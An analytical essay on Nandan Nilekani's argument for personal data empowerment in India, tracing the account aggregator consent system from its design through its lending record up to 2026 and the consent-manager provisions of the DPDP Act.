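# Nandan Nilekani on personal data, consent and data for AI

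## 2017 to 2018: the case for treating personal data as an asset of the individual

Nandan Nilekani is an Indian software entrepreneur and was the first head of Aadhaar, India's national identity programme. He co-founded the technology services company Infosys in 1981 and left it in 2009 to join the government, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Nandan Nilekani* (2020). He ran Aadhaar until 2014 and later returned to Infosys as chairman. Since 2017 he has argued that people should be able to obtain the records that banks, companies and government offices hold about them, and use those records to get a loan, medical care or a job. He calls this data empowerment, and has argued that India needs it as well as data protection, which limits what others may do with a person's data.

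The argument depends on India's public digital systems. Aadhaar gives a resident a random 12-digit number, linked to a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans, so that a bank or phone company can check who a customer is. The Unified Payments Interface (UPI), launched in 2016, moves money between accounts at different banks, usually by phone. Both belong to India Stack, the set of Indian public systems for identity, payments and data sharing. iSPIRT, a volunteer technology think tank, worked on much of its software. Nilekani wrote in *Data to the People* (2018), an essay for the magazine Foreign Affairs, that Aadhaar had enrolled 1.21 billion people and that UPI carried 246 million payments in June 2018.

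### From digital records to credit

Nilekani's best-known line is that Indians will be "data rich before they become economically rich". He used a version of it in a speech at an economics conference in Delhi on 22 July 2017, which Governance Now's *India needs a data empowerment law* (2017) printed at length. The next month, he and his associates opened with it when they presented their case at a seminar of the think tank Carnegie India, as Founding Fuel's *How data is eating the world, and what India needs to do* reported. He repeated it through 2018, in talks and in the Foreign Affairs essay. The date he predicted was less consistent. In August 2017 he said India would become data rich in three years, according to The Hindu, and in Goa in 2018 he again said three years, in a talk transcribed as ThePrint's *India can offer a radically new way of looking at data*.

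Nilekani gave the fullest version of this argument in 2018 to the All India Management Association (AIMA), which published it as *Nandan Nilekani explains how India is going Digital*. He began by saying that an Indian with a smartphone and a payment app leaves much the same data trail as an American, on perhaps a twentieth of the income. Small firms also leave a trail, because the national goods and services tax (GST), which began in 2017, put about 10 million businesses on one database, from large companies to neighbourhood hairdressers. Many of them file their sales invoice by invoice.

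Small firms struggle to borrow because banks have lent against assets, and a small trader has few. But her invoices show what her business earns. She can request them from the tax system and pass them to a lender, who judges from the flow of sales whether she is likely to repay. Nilekani called this flow-based lending. In Delhi he had given the example of a trucker who borrows on the strength of last month's electronic toll records. Such lending requires that borrowers have the right to get their records out of the institutions that hold them and to decide who sees them. Pramanik's *Need policy against data colonisation* reported that, in a lecture that August, Nilekani predicted India's next cycle of growth would come from small businesses that could borrow in this way.

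The weakest step in the argument is substituting records for assets. A lender can learn something about a borrower from collateral, and can also seize it if the borrower stops paying. A toll record provides information but gives the lender nothing to seize. Records should therefore help most where the obstacle was the lender's lack of information, which Nilekani called a "knowledge asymmetry", and less where the borrower is a bad risk or the loan is too small to be worth making. Records can also count against people, since an invoice history includes bad quarters.

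"Rich" also overstates the position of the poorest. Nilekani said in his AIMA talk that 250 to 300 million Indians had smartphones and another 350 million had basic phones, which leaves roughly half the population, including children, with neither. Khera (2019), in *Aadhaar*, described people who had lost pensions, food rations and hospital services through problems with the identity system, and linked more than twenty deaths in the state of Jharkhand to refused rations. Nilekani acknowledged in his essay that fingerprint scanners often fail on the calloused hands of manual labourers, and proposed more training and staff.

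### The advertising example

Nilekani thought India could not copy the American internet because its advertising market was too small for its population. Business Standard's *Give Data Access to Consumers, Not Companies, Says Nandan Nilekani* (2017) reports his reasoning from a talk in Bengaluru. India spent about $10 billion a year on advertising for more than a billion people, or less than $10 per person. He concluded that services funded by advertising would reach no more than the 50 million or so who were better off. The article does not explain how he got from one figure to the other. If advertisers spent the whole $10 billion on the richest 50 million people, they would spend $200 on each, which may be the kind of revenue he had in mind.

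The $10 billion covers every medium. Lightspeed's *Advertising to #thenext300million in India* (2018), a post from a venture capital firm, put television at $5.5 billion, print at $2.5 billion and digital at $2 billion. In Goa, Nilekani also used $2 billion as the figure for digital advertising. That $2 billion is about $4 for each of the 481 million internet users he counted in his essay.

So there was less advertising money than his example suggested, but his conclusion about reach does not hold as stated. Nilekani told AIMA that 375 million Indians were already on social media. A global platform can serve hundreds of millions of people who bring in almost no revenue, because each additional user costs it very little. The example better supports a claim about what Indian companies could afford to build. Nilekani made that claim later, in NDTV's *Miniscule Ad Business, India Can't Create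 Social Media Giants* (2022), where he said that Indian advertising revenue was too small to create companies like Facebook. The example also supports the positive half of his case, since someone living on $2,000 a year probably has more to gain from a cheaper loan than from a better-targeted advertisement.

### Inversion, monopoly and "data colonisation"

Nilekani called the remedy inversion. Companies had gathered data to sell things to people, and he wanted people to take out the same data and use it themselves. His article in The Week, *India must become the world’s first Data Democracy*, describes a farmer who collects her call records, bank statements, electricity readings and purchases of farm supplies, and shares them with a new lender to get a loan at a lower rate. The Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which his team presented at the Carnegie India seminar, also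 inverted consent. Consent usually lets a company use data it has collected, but under DEPA it is closer to an order, with the customer telling her bank to send her statement to a lender she names.

Nilekani wanted the government to let people download their tax and other official records, and he wanted regulators to make the firms they supervise release customers' data in a standard format. Above all, he wanted what he called a data empowerment law, which would require Indian companies, foreign companies and the state to give people their data back.

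One of Nilekani's targets was monopoly. A company with more data makes a better product, which draws more users, who supply more data. The company can then enter a related market, as Netflix did when it went from distributing films and series to making them. Nilekani pointed out that Google and Facebook took 71% of American digital advertising, and that two companies held about 90% of Chinese mobile payments. He argued that competition would revive if customers could carry their history to a rival. That seems right for a borrower who wants to change banks, but it is less clear for a search engine because, as he noted himself, data can be copied without loss. The old company keeps its copy and everything it has learned from other users' data. Sanjay Anandram, a venture capitalist at the seminar, doubted that businesses would hand over even a copy.

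Nilekani used "data colonisation" in more than one sense. In Delhi he meant that data was held offshore, beyond the reach of Indian law. In The Week he meant that companies profit from users' data without sharing the profit fairly with them, and he added that domestic companies pose the same threat as foreign ones. The two problems need different remedies, because requiring data to stay on Indian servers helps Indian courts and regulators reach it but does not make companies share their profits with users.

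Nilekani's position on compulsory local data storage shifted. The Hindu reported that in Delhi he backed China's practice of making companies store Chinese users' data inside the country, though the words it quoted are a little softer. He said anyone drafting a law would "have to talk about data sovereignty" and that the Chinese "are very clear" on the matter. At the Carnegie India seminar, according to The Hindu, he complained that data was "being vacuumed out of the country" but denied that inversion was protectionism. In the 2018 essay, he described compulsory local storage as part of the Chinese model and India as the open alternative.

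In January 2019 the industrialist Mukesh Ambani urged the prime minister to move towards data localisation and called for a national movement against data colonisation (Mohan, 2019). In *Data as a national asset*, Mishra (2024) argues that the Indian state came to see data colonialism as a question of control by Indians, and by extension by companies based in India, which is quite different from control by the user.

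Nilekani traced his interest in a privacy law to a letter he wrote to the prime minister in May 2010, according to Mint's *Law on privacy, data protection should apply to everyone, says Nandan Nilekani* (2018). His timing in July 2017 was still awkward, because the Supreme Court was then considering whether Indians had a fundamental right to privacy, in a case that grew out of Aadhaar. Financial Express' *Aadhaar case* (2017) reported him as saying that the privacy debate was drawing attention away from using data to benefit people. The court recognised the right on 24 August. In his 2018 talks he treated protection as a given, wanted the law to bind government agencies as well as companies, and asked for empowerment as well as protection.

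### Four approaches to data

In 2018 Nilekani compared India's approach to personal data with those of the United States, Europe and China. The United States had mostly left companies alone. He credited Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields platforms from liability for what their users post, with the industry's growth, but blamed it for letting companies avoid responsibility for what third parties did with users' data. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, moved the burden of privacy from the user to the company. He thought this was a major improvement, though he thought a law could only deter abuse, not prevent it. China put control and national security first, and he acknowledged that only China had produced companies to rival the American giants. India's approach was to build digital infrastructure as a public good and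 let people use their own data through it.

The comparison is uneven because it sets laws and practices already in force elsewhere against an Indian model that, in mid-2018, consisted of a voluntary consent standard, some central bank guidelines and a draft bill. Access to one's own data was not a purely Indian idea either. The GDPR contains a right to data portability, and Nilekani had told his Delhi audience that Britain was making its largest banks open up their data to promote competition. The shared identity and payment system underlying the Indian model was more distinctive. The model persuaded some foreign readers. *Who Controls Your Data* (Dhar, 2018) recommended it to anyone who wanted individual control over data.

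### Access, control, ownership and sale

Calling data an asset conflates access, control, ownership and sale. Access means getting a copy, and control means deciding who else may have it and for what purpose. Ownership in the ordinary sense would let a person exclude everyone else, and sale would let her give up her claim for money. The farmer with her electricity readings needs access and a fair amount of control, but she does not need to own the data.

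Nilekani moved between arguing for ownership of data and arguing for access to it. In The Week, inversion meant declaring the user the owner of her data. In the 2018 essay he still wrote that people must assert ownership to benefit, but he conceded that ownership is "still unclear" when three or four parties are involved in a transaction, and he based his case on access, where he saw a growing consensus. Access is easier to defend because DEPA was meant to cover derived data such as credit scores, and it is hard to say that a borrower owns a score that a company has worked out from her history by its own methods.

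In March 2018 Nilekani told a conference in Kochi that people could take their data and "monetise it for yourself – not for somebody else". Both Scroll.in's *Indians can monetise their data to get better healthcare and easier loans* and DNA (2018) reported this as selling data. But the returns he listed were credit, health care and skills, and nobody in his examples pays cash for a record. In his essay he praised account aggregators, companies that pass on financial data with the customer's consent, partly because the law forbids them to sell it. By "monetise" he seems to have meant using one's records to get better terms. This is not entirely distinct from selling data, since a borrower who gets a lower interest rate for sharing her bank statements has still traded some of her privacy.

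Treating data as property also works badly when one record concerns several people. The farmer's call log lists everyone she rang, and an invoice names both a buyer and a seller. Khera (2026), in *Data and privacy*, writes of "data shadows", information about a person that arises from what other people do, as when an app reads a friend's contact list. The friend's consent does not cover the people on the list. The Internet Democracy Project, in *Is the fourth way going far enough*, its response to India's 2018 draft data protection bill, asked for the law to cover some non-personal data too, such as data used to draw inferences about a group. In his essay, Nilekani treated the involvement of several parties only as a puzzle about ownership.

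Khera's larger objection is that privacy is a right, and a market in personal data would make it something to trade. She borrows the philosopher Debra Satz's tests for a "noxious" market, which include whether people trade out of desperation and whether they understand the terms, and finds that the market for personal data has all the characteristics of one. Much of her case is about advertising and data brokers, which Nilekani also attacked. Her examples of weak consent are more relevant to his scheme. People entitled to welfare had to sign a consent to data sharing or give up the benefit. A poor borrower whose only willing lender asks for a year of bank statements is in much the same position.

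Nilekani answered in Goa, "Of course, we must have protection. But there's more than that." This addresses the complaint that he neglected privacy but not the one about pressure, and he had told his Delhi audience that he doubted anybody had ever read the consent they signed.

Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer on the panel with him at the Carnegie India seminar, took that doubt further. "We don't need consent, we need accountability," he said, arguing that companies should not be able to use a customer's agreement as an excuse for whatever they did next. Carnegie India's summary records the same split among the participants. The government committee under the retired judge B.N. Srikrishna, which produced the draft bill in July 2018, took a position partly similar to Matthan's. It described the relationship between a person and the body that processes her data as fiduciary, or based on trust,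 according to People's Archive of Rural India's *A Free and Fair Digital Economy*. The committee called that body a "data fiduciary", a term Nilekani used in his essay for a consent manager acting for the individual. He still welcomed the committee's report and told an audience that it took empowerment into account, as Inc42 reported.

Arun Mohan Sukumar, who ran an internet governance programme at the Observer Research Foundation, a Delhi think tank, asked who would gain from inversion. In India Foundation's *The Making of a Swadeshi Data Movement* (2017), he compared it to the campaign for home-made cloth under British rule. He argued that the proposal's backers expected users to take their data back from foreign platforms and give it to Indian start-ups that lacked large data sets. He thought better local services would be a real benefit, but warned that in some cases the law might require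 people to hand over their data in return for public services.

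## 2016 to 2021: how the consent system was designed

India's financial regulators started work on the first part of the consent system before Nilekani began his public campaign. In December 2014 the regulators for banking, securities, insurance and pensions recommended a service that would let a person see all her accounts in one place, according to *Data Empowerment And Protection Architecture* (2020), a discussion paper from NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank. Around July 2015 the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, had the idea of licensing companies to provide this service, according to MediaNama's *RBI issues in-principle licenses to 5 Account Aggregators* (2018). The bank's *Non-Banking Financial Company* (2016) directions, dated 2 September 2016, created these companies, called account aggregators, and let them pass a customer's records to another institution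 if she agrees. The central bank adopted the IT ministry's standard for recording such consent electronically.

iSPIRT worked these pieces into a general design for any kind of personal data, with "consent manager" as the general name for the intermediary. At the August 2017 seminar, Nilekani gave the opening talk and Sanjay Jain, an iSPIRT volunteer, presented the technical model, according to the agenda in Carnegie India's *Who Owns Personal Data* (2017). In a later post, iSPIRT's *How To Empower 1.3 Billion Citizens With Their Data*, the group called empowerment and protection "co-dependent" and proposed designing for both together.

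The government published the 2020 discussion paper, but the acknowledgements thank iSPIRT's team for preparing it, so it is largely the designers' own account of their system. The acknowledgements also list Nilekani among the "thought leaders" who helped with the rollout. His documented role was to argue for the system in public and advise people working on it. None of these documents credits him with writing the rules or the technical standard.

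The rollout was slow. Five companies had preliminary approval as aggregators by November 2018. In July 2019 the heads of major banks attended a first demonstration, which also introduced Sahamati, a non-profit alliance meant to set common practices for the industry. The central bank published technical specifications in November 2019. NITI Aayog expected a public launch in autumn 2020, but the launch came in September 2021.

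### The consent artefact

Suppose a shopkeeper wants a loan to buy stock. She has no property to pledge, but her bank account shows six months of takings, and she is willing to let a lender see them. Under the 2016 directions, her agreement takes the form of a consent artefact, a standardised record that each institution's software can read and check. The Reserve Bank of India prescribes what it must contain:

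| Required field | The shopkeeper's consent |
|---|---|
| Identity of the customer, with optional contact details | Her name and phone number |
| Nature of the information requested | Six months of transactions in her bank account |
| Purpose | Assessing her application for a loan |
| Identity of any recipients | The lender she has chosen |
| Address for a notice every time someone uses the consent to get data | A web address |
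| Creation date, expiry date, and the aggregator's identity and signature | Valid for one month, signed by her aggregator |
| Anything else the central bank prescribes | Nothing further in this example |

*eConsent*, a guide from CDPI, which advises governments on digital systems, also covers how often the recipient may fetch the data. A lender needs one statement to decide on a loan, but may want a new one every month to see how the borrower is doing.

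NITI Aayog summarised the principles behind the artefact with the acronym ORGANS: open, revocable, granular, auditable, notice and secure. Open means all institutions use the same published standards, so any licensed aggregator can connect to them. Consent is revocable if the customer can withdraw it at any stage, and granular if she can set separate terms for each kind of data, such as by sharing her bank transactions but not her investments. To make consent auditable, institutions digitally sign and log every step, so none can later deny requesting or sending data. Notice means the customer gets a message when she gives or revokes consent, and whenever an institution requests, sends or refuses data. Security has to be part of the design from the start, with encryption and checks for tampering along the whole route.

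Although this is much better than a page of terms and conditions with one button at the bottom, the principles mostly concern the quality of the record. A signed log can help prove that a lender asked for too much, but it cannot show whether the shopkeeper understood what she was agreeing to. The paper lists informed consent as a separate guiding principle, and it is the hardest to build into software.

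### A loan application, from request to revocation

The paper was written with shopkeepers like this one in mind. It estimated that 92% of small businesses had no access to formal credit and that 20 to 25 trillion rupees of demand for credit went unmet, or roughly $300 billion. (The paper's conversion, $35 billion, is too low by a factor of about ten.) The digital rights group SFLC.IN objected that the paper attributed the shortfall to missing data and trust without examining other causes, such as people's lack of digital devices and skills.

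*The design of a data governance system* (Tiwari, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes how a data request is handled. Two of its four authors worked at iSPIRT and two at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. The shopkeeper registers with an aggregator and tells it where she has accounts. When she applies for the loan, the lender picks a standard template stating which data it needs, why and for how long, and sends the request to the aggregator. The aggregator shows her the terms and must tell her about her right to complain. If she agrees, the aggregator sends the artefact to her bank.

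The bank checks that the consent is valid, that the dates and purpose match, and that the aggregator is genuine. It then signs the records digitally so that the lender can detect any alteration. After that, it encrypts them and sends them to the aggregator, which confirms the lender's identity and forwards the file.

The bank sees the artefact and the records it already held. The lender sees six months of transactions. The aggregator sees who is asking for which data and why, but NITI Aayog calls it "data blind" because only the lender can decrypt the transactions. The central bank also forbids aggregators to keep customers' financial information or use it for anything else. Encryption does more than the central bank's directions to stop aggregators from reading the data. The directions still define an aggregator's business as "consolidating, organizing and presenting" customers' information,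 which a company cannot do with files it cannot read. An aggregator can also learn about customers from the log of requests. If it handles five loan requests for one customer in a month, it can guess that she is short of money.

Tiwari and colleagues go further and write that the bank and the lender do not know each other's identity. This is hard to reconcile with the directions, because the artefact that the bank has to check names the recipient, and the lender receives records that carry the bank's signature.

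The central bank does not set the aggregator's price and requires only a transparent, published pricing policy approved by the company's board. NITI Aayog expected that aggregators would often charge the lender, because people are used to getting such services free, and reported that banks had agreed to supply data at no charge for the time being. NITI Aayog also wanted aggregators to have incentives close to those of their customers, but the fee model works against this, because an aggregator that charges lenders for each transfer earns money only when the customer agrees. Customers can switch aggregators easily, which should restrain bad behaviour somewhat, but a borrower in a hurry will probably use whichever one the lender suggests.

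If the shopkeeper gets the loan and agrees to let the lender fetch a new statement every month, she can later revoke that consent for all or part of the data. The aggregator then sends the bank a new artefact, and the bank stops releasing the data for which she has withdrawn consent. Revocation does not delete the statements the lender has already fetched, but the lender may use them only as the original artefact allowed. She still has to repay the loan.

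Tiwari and colleagues include deletion in their definition of revocable consent, whereas the directions provide only for revoking consent "to obtain" information. They also concede that the architecture cannot assure a customer that the lender will keep to the agreed purpose and period. In an earlier speech, the BIS's *Remarks at Account Aggregator Ecosystem Go-Live*, the speaker was less cautious, saying that the owners of data control what they share, with whom and "for how long". In 2020 the consent standard specified only how to let a recipient store data. The designers later took up the problem of how a lender could view or query records without keeping a copy.

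The example uses bank transactions because tax invoices, which the trader in Nilekani's speeches uses to get a loan, were not available through the system at its launch. The central bank added the national tax network as a data source only in November 2022.

### Why the consent manager is a separate company

Without such a system, an Indian borrower could print her statements and have them notarised, or she could give a financial app her banking password. The app would then log in as her and copy what it found, a practice called screen scraping. A password usually opens the whole account until the customer changes it, so the app may see far more than six months of transactions, and the bank may be unable to tell the app from its customer. The directions therefore forbid aggregators to request or store passwords, PINs or private keys, or to carry out transactions for customers. With an artefact,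 the bank knows that another company is asking and can refuse anything outside the terms.

Solving the password problem did not require a new type of company, since a bank could hand data directly to a lender. In Britain's open banking system, the firm that uses the data also collects the consent. NITI Aayog thought this would work badly in India, where many people would need to give consent by voice or video, or with an agent's help. It wanted specialist companies to compete to find ways of collecting consent from them.

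Banks and lenders also have conflicts of interest, because a bank has a reason to keep a customer's records from its rivals and a lender has a reason to ask for more data than it needs. An aggregator that neither takes deposits nor lends has less reason to do either, and the central bank bars aggregators from running any other business.

The arrangement also saves work. If ten banks each connected directly to the same fifty lenders, they would need 500 links. With a common standard, each institution can build one interface, 60 in all, and new aggregators can use the same interfaces.

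### Objections to the design

In Founding Fuel's report on the 2017 seminar, N S Ramnath compared the system to UPI. He pointed out that most people understand money and know what they are doing when they transfer it, but that this is not true of many kinds of data. Manish Sharma, who ran a forum on health technology, told him that medical records are more complex than payments or loans. Even a bank statement can reveal more than its owner expects, since six months of transactions may include payments to a clinic or a political party as well as a shop's takings.

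NITI Aayog proposed templates that would limit each request to the minimum data needed for its purpose, along with deliberate delays before people share sensitive records. In 2020 these were mostly plans. In *Data Empowerment is a result of Data Rights*, the Internet Freedom Foundation asked for safeguards to ensure informed consent and for a policy less centred on models from finance.

Ramnath expected the most difficulty from businesses, which use data to keep customers from leaving. Earlier in 2017, ICICI Bank had blocked UPI transactions through the payments app PhonePe. To overcome such resistance, the designers relied on two rules. Under the directions, a bank must release records when it receives a valid artefact, and under DEPA's principles, an institution that wants data from the system must also supply it. The central bank did not make the second rule binding on the institutions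 it regulates until October 2023. In August 2020, almost four years after the directions, about ten banks and finance companies were adopting the technology, which suggests that the rules were not enough to make the industry adopt it quickly.

The designers also compromised on derived data, such as credit scores, which companies would most like to keep to themselves. The 2020 paper still included this data in principle, but warned that sharing it might expose a company's methods and left the details to later guidelines. The central bank's list of shareable information still did not include credit scores in 2024.

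DEPA also applies only once someone has collected the data. NITI Aayog noted that the electronic consent standard could record permission to collect data as well as to share it, but that DEPA used it only for sharing. This matters little for bank statements, because banks have to record their customers' transactions anyway, but more for an app that tracks users' locations without needing to. If DEPA made location data easy to share, it could give the app's company another reason to collect it.

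The designers left rules on data collection to a data protection bill that Parliament had not yet passed. SFLC.IN wanted the government to finish the framework only after the bill became law, and complained that the drafters had consulted no civil society organisations. It also wrote that DEPA would operate in a "regulatory vacuum". This was fair for sectors such as e-commerce and social media, but less so for finance, where the central bank could inspect an aggregator or cancel its registration.

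The designers accepted part of the case that Matthan and others had made in 2017 for putting accountability ahead of consent. Under the 2020 paper's principles, an institution remains responsible for preventing misuse even when a customer has consented, and the law should punish institutions that fail in this responsibility. The paper concedes that "consent alone cannot be the only backstop to prevent data misuse", and calls for a data protection authority, a law on the use of data, and industry bodies to write detailed rules for each sector. Matthan later worked with the designers, and Tiwari and colleagues thank him for a close collaboration that shaped their paper.

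When account aggregators launched in September 2021, India had not yet passed its data protection law or set up a data protection authority. A shopkeeper who thought an aggregator had mishandled her consent could complain to the company, which had a month to respond, and then appeal to the central bank.

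## 2021 to 2026: account aggregators in use and consent managers in law

Account aggregators had been operating for five years when Nilekani addressed an open finance conference in Mumbai on 15 October 2026. He said Indians were giving about one million consents a day, which institutions were using to pull data 12 million times a day. According to webindia123's *Nilekani calls for wider use of financial data* (2026), he said the system reached 20% of adults and he wanted it to pass 50% within two to three years. He also summarized his 2017 argument, saying that people without assets "get access to credit by monetizing the data streams".

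He also said UPI had 550 million monthly users, or about half of adults. The comparison probably overstates the use of account aggregators. A fifth of adults is roughly 200 million people, and Free Press Journal's *RBI To Make Account Aggregators Interoperable, Allow CAS Bank Deposits* put the total number of linked accounts at 338 million, so Nilekani was most likely counting everyone who had ever linked an account, not monthly users. But people pay for things every day and seldom apply for a loan, so the system could serve its purpose with far less traffic than UPI.

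Twelve data pulls for every new consent suggests that many consents are standing permissions, which let an institution fetch new data for months. This is an inference, since one consent can also cover several accounts. Other figures support it. Sahamati's *Credit Reimagined* (2026) reported that 12 of 16 surveyed lenders used the system to monitor borrowers after lending to them. IANS's *India's Account Aggregator ecosystem facilitates nearly 3.8 crore financial services in FY26* (2026) reported that nearly 60 million people used the system to manage their money. Apps for managing money need regularly updated data.

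Nilekani wanted the system to grow by adding income tax records, provident fund (retirement savings) records, small savings schemes and utility payments. He also wanted it to reach street vendors and self-help groups, which pool members' savings and lend to them. His dream, quoted in Rediff's *How Account Aggregator Can Boost Credit For Gig Workers* (2026), was for a woman selling vegetables on the street "to get daily credit to buy supplies".

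His list of data to add also included electronic toll records, the basis of the trucker's loan he had described in Delhi nine years earlier. The shopkeeper's tax invoices were already available through the system, but only one of Sahamati's 16 lenders used the tax network's records to decide on loans, partly because those records leave out a firm's purchases. Bank data made up 97.6% of linked accounts between April and September 2025.

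### Evidence on lending

Sahamati estimates in *Account Aggregator Powers ₹3.82 Lakh Crore in Credit* (2026) that lenders used the system for 36.8 million loans, worth 3.82 trillion rupees, in the year to March 2026. That was 11.8% of all loans to individuals and small businesses by number and 8.4% by value. A Prop News Time article on April to September 2025 cited a Sahamati figure of nearly one in ten for personal loans alone.

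Sahamati extrapolated these totals. For that half-year, the 16 lenders reported 934 billion rupees of loans. They accounted for 63.6% of consents for lending, so Sahamati scaled their total up to 1.47 trillion, assuming that other lenders lent a similar amount per consent. The totals also include loans that borrowers would have got anyway. Nearly half the loans by number were for consumer durables such as household appliances. Sahamati notes that lenders usually decide on these loans using credit bureau records, which show how people repaid earlier loans, and typically do not need a bank statement.

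Better evidence comes from a comparison of these loans with others, which Sahamati and the credit bureau CRIF made for the year to June 2026. Business Standard's editorial *Seamless credit network* (2026) gives some of the results. First-time borrowers accounted for 28.5% of business loans of 1 million to 2.5 million rupees at lenders using the system, against 8.6% at other lenders. For personal loans, the shares were 9% and 3.8%.

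The business loan figures compare two groups of lenders, and those that adopted the system may already have been looking for new borrowers. Access to more data also does not make a lender more willing to lend to first-time borrowers. CRIF High Mark's *Finsight Digital Report* (2026) found that their share at online finance companies fell from 14.2% in June 2024 to 11.4% in June 2026, while account aggregator lending grew quickly.

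The figures on missed payments are more striking. Among loans for motorcycles and scooters, 0.5% of those made through the system were more than 90 days overdue, compared with 5.3% of conventional loans. Better information probably doesn't explain all of this tenfold gap. People who can share their bank records electronically may have steadier incomes than people who cannot. Loans made through the system are also likely to be newer, because such lending roughly doubled in a year, and newer loans have had less time to go bad. The editorial does not indicate whether the study compared loans of the same age.

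The Centre for Advanced Financial Research and Learning, which the Reserve Bank set up, studied places instead of loans and found that greater exposure to the rollout was associated with higher local economic activity. This approach can detect effects that lenders' records miss, but the more exposed places may have differed in other ways. According to the editorial, the result does not establish cause.

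The best support for Nilekani's underlying idea comes from research on UPI. *Breaking Barriers to Financial Access* used data on all Indian consumer loans and found that digital payments helped new borrowers get formal credit. Banks mostly lent more to people with good credit records, and only financial technology companies lent to first-time borrowers. Credit grew most where internet access was cheap and many people had recently opened bank accounts. A record of digital payments can therefore probably help people get a first loan, but the study did not test account aggregators.

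None of this evidence isolates the effect of account aggregators on access to credit, interest rates or defaults. There is hardly any evidence on interest rates beyond a case study in *Credit Reimagined* that attributes better rates at one lender, L&T Finance, to the system. A more convincing study might follow customers of banks that joined the network at different times, or have a lender offer data sharing to a random half of its applicants.

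### Who has gained so far

The main beneficiaries so far seem to be people who already had bank accounts and some access to credit. At the lenders that reported to Sahamati, first-time borrowers took 18.2% of the loans in 2025-26, and even a first-time borrower may be a well-paid graduate. Home loans and loans against property, which go to people who are buying property or already own it, grew more than sevenfold in number to 109,000 and averaged 1.9 million rupees each.

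Unsecured business loans are closest to the loans Nilekani describes. They made up 2.3% of the loans by number in *Credit Reimagined*. If that share held for the whole of 2025-26, there were about 850,000 of them that year. In the same year, the network verified nearly 6.8 million accounts for trading futures and options.

CGAP (2025), a financial inclusion partnership based at the World Bank, surveyed 1,860 smartphone users in 2024. Among those who had not used an account aggregator for a loan, 30% had heard of the system, up from 12% a year earlier. About 71% of respondents said they would consider sharing data for a better loan offer. CGAP's *Convenience drives rapid adoption of account aggregators in India* reports that salaried employees knew most about the system and unemployed people least. The survey left out people without smartphones, so the gap in awareness across the whole population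 is probably wider. Nilekani acknowledged the problem in October when he said, "We have to go beyond salaried".

The gain in security is clearer. Before account aggregators, lenders got 40% of bank statements through customers' online banking logins, according to one technology supplier's figures in *Credit Reimagined*. That share has fallen to 16%, while account aggregators now supply 37%. The figures are only indicative, but they suggest that many borrowers no longer have to give a lender access to their whole account to prove their income.

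### Interoperability, self-regulation and fees

The designers had expected a common standard to let any lender reach any bank, but lenders had to sign up with each aggregator separately and often worked with only a few. Business Standard's *Cutoff for interoperability in account aggregator network now December 1* (2026) explains that lenders lost applicants whose bank had no connection to the aggregator the lender used. On 7 October 2026, the Reserve Bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced that a customer who registers with one aggregator would be able to have her data fetched through any of them. The Reserve Bank's technology subsidiary later moved the deadline from 31 December to 1 December. Nikhil Kurhe, who runs the technology supplier Finarkein, expected some of the larger banks to take longer.

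The network's first common fee model also started on 1 December. Lenders used to make separate deals with aggregators and technology suppliers, and banks got nothing for supplying data. Under the new model, the lender pays the aggregator a standard fee, and the aggregator passes shares of it to the bank and to Sahamati, as described in Business Standard's *Account aggregator network's new pricing model rollout postponed by a month* (2026). Banks receive their share only if they meet service standards, according to IANS's *New fee-sharing, reconciliation rules kick in for India's Account Aggregator network* (2026). This gives banks a reason to fulfil more requests. *Credit Reimagined*, which covers April to September 2025, reports that about a third still went unfulfilled.

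Nobody may charge the customer directly, though lenders could recover the cost by charging more for loans. Nilekani supported fee income because aggregators need a viable business. But the model extends a conflict of interest in the original design. The bank, like the aggregator, now earns money from data sharing only when a customer agrees to it. So does Sahamati, which the Reserve Bank recognises as the industry's self-regulator. Sahamati must therefore police an activity that funds it, although the Reserve Bank still licenses the aggregators and can act against them directly.

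### Consent managers in the DPDP Act

Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection (DPDP) Act in August 2023, and the government notified the rules in November 2025. Under the Act, a consent manager is a body, registered with the new Data Protection Board, that lets a person give, review and withdraw consent. The Act calls that person the data principal. It calls an organisation that decides why and how to process her data, such as a lender, a data fiduciary. The rules require consent managers to act in a fiduciary capacity towards her, which is closer to how Nilekani used "fiduciary" in 2018.

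A consent manager must be an Indian company with a net worth of at least 20 million rupees. It must avoid conflicts of interest with the data fiduciaries it serves, keep records of consent for at least seven years and be unable to read the data that passes through it. In one example in the rules, a customer uses a consent manager to tell one bank to send her statement to another. This is essentially DEPA, and the law allows it in any sector.

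The law takes effect in stages. The provisions setting up the board took effect in November 2025, and those on registering consent managers followed a year later. Under the government's timetable, most of the remaining provisions begin in May 2027, including those on notice, valid consent, withdrawal, access and erasure. So in December 2026 a company could apply to become a consent manager, but the duties that would give customers a reason to use one were still months away.

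The Act does not contain the right to data portability that Nilekani's 2017 proposal implied. A data principal will be able to get a summary of her data, find out which organisations have received it, and have it corrected or erased. But she has no general right to a machine-readable copy, or to make a company send her records to a competitor. The draft bills of 2018 and 2019 included such a right, but the government left it out of its new draft in 2022. A consent manager can carry a customer's instruction to a shopping site or a ride-hailing company, but the Act does not require the company to follow it. The Reserve Bank's directions do require banks to release data, so Nilekani's data empowerment law exists, in effect, only for finance.

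### Consent in lending and health care

The Act requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous". It also limits consent to data necessary for the stated purpose. In the Act's example, a telemedicine app cannot rely on a patient's consent to read her phone's contact list, because it does not need the list to treat her. This limit protects loan applicants less, since a lender can argue that it needs six months of bank transactions to judge whether an applicant will repay.

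Lenders also tend to request bank data from people who are in a poor position to refuse. Sahamati reports that, for small personal loans, finance companies use this data when applicants want to borrow more or have failed to qualify on other information. Sharing it gives such an applicant a second chance, but her consent is hardly free if refusing means no loan. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022) studied a more severe version of the problem among financially stressed users of instant loan apps. The apps collected details such as location, reference contacts and financial text messages, and users accepted harsh terms and gave up sensitive data because they felt indebted to the lender. Account aggregators handle a narrower set of records under tighter rules, but they do not reduce the borrower's need for the loan.

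The pressure can continue after the loan. Seven of Sahamati's 16 lenders used the system to collect debts, and with a standing permission, a lender could see when a borrower's wages arrive. The borrower can revoke that permission, but under the Act she bears the consequences of withdrawing consent. The Act also exempts lenders from most consent requirements when they look into the finances of someone who has defaulted. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls the aggregator system the world's most developed example of governing how data is retrieved rather than how it is stored. That leaves a gap, because the lender still has its copy of the data.

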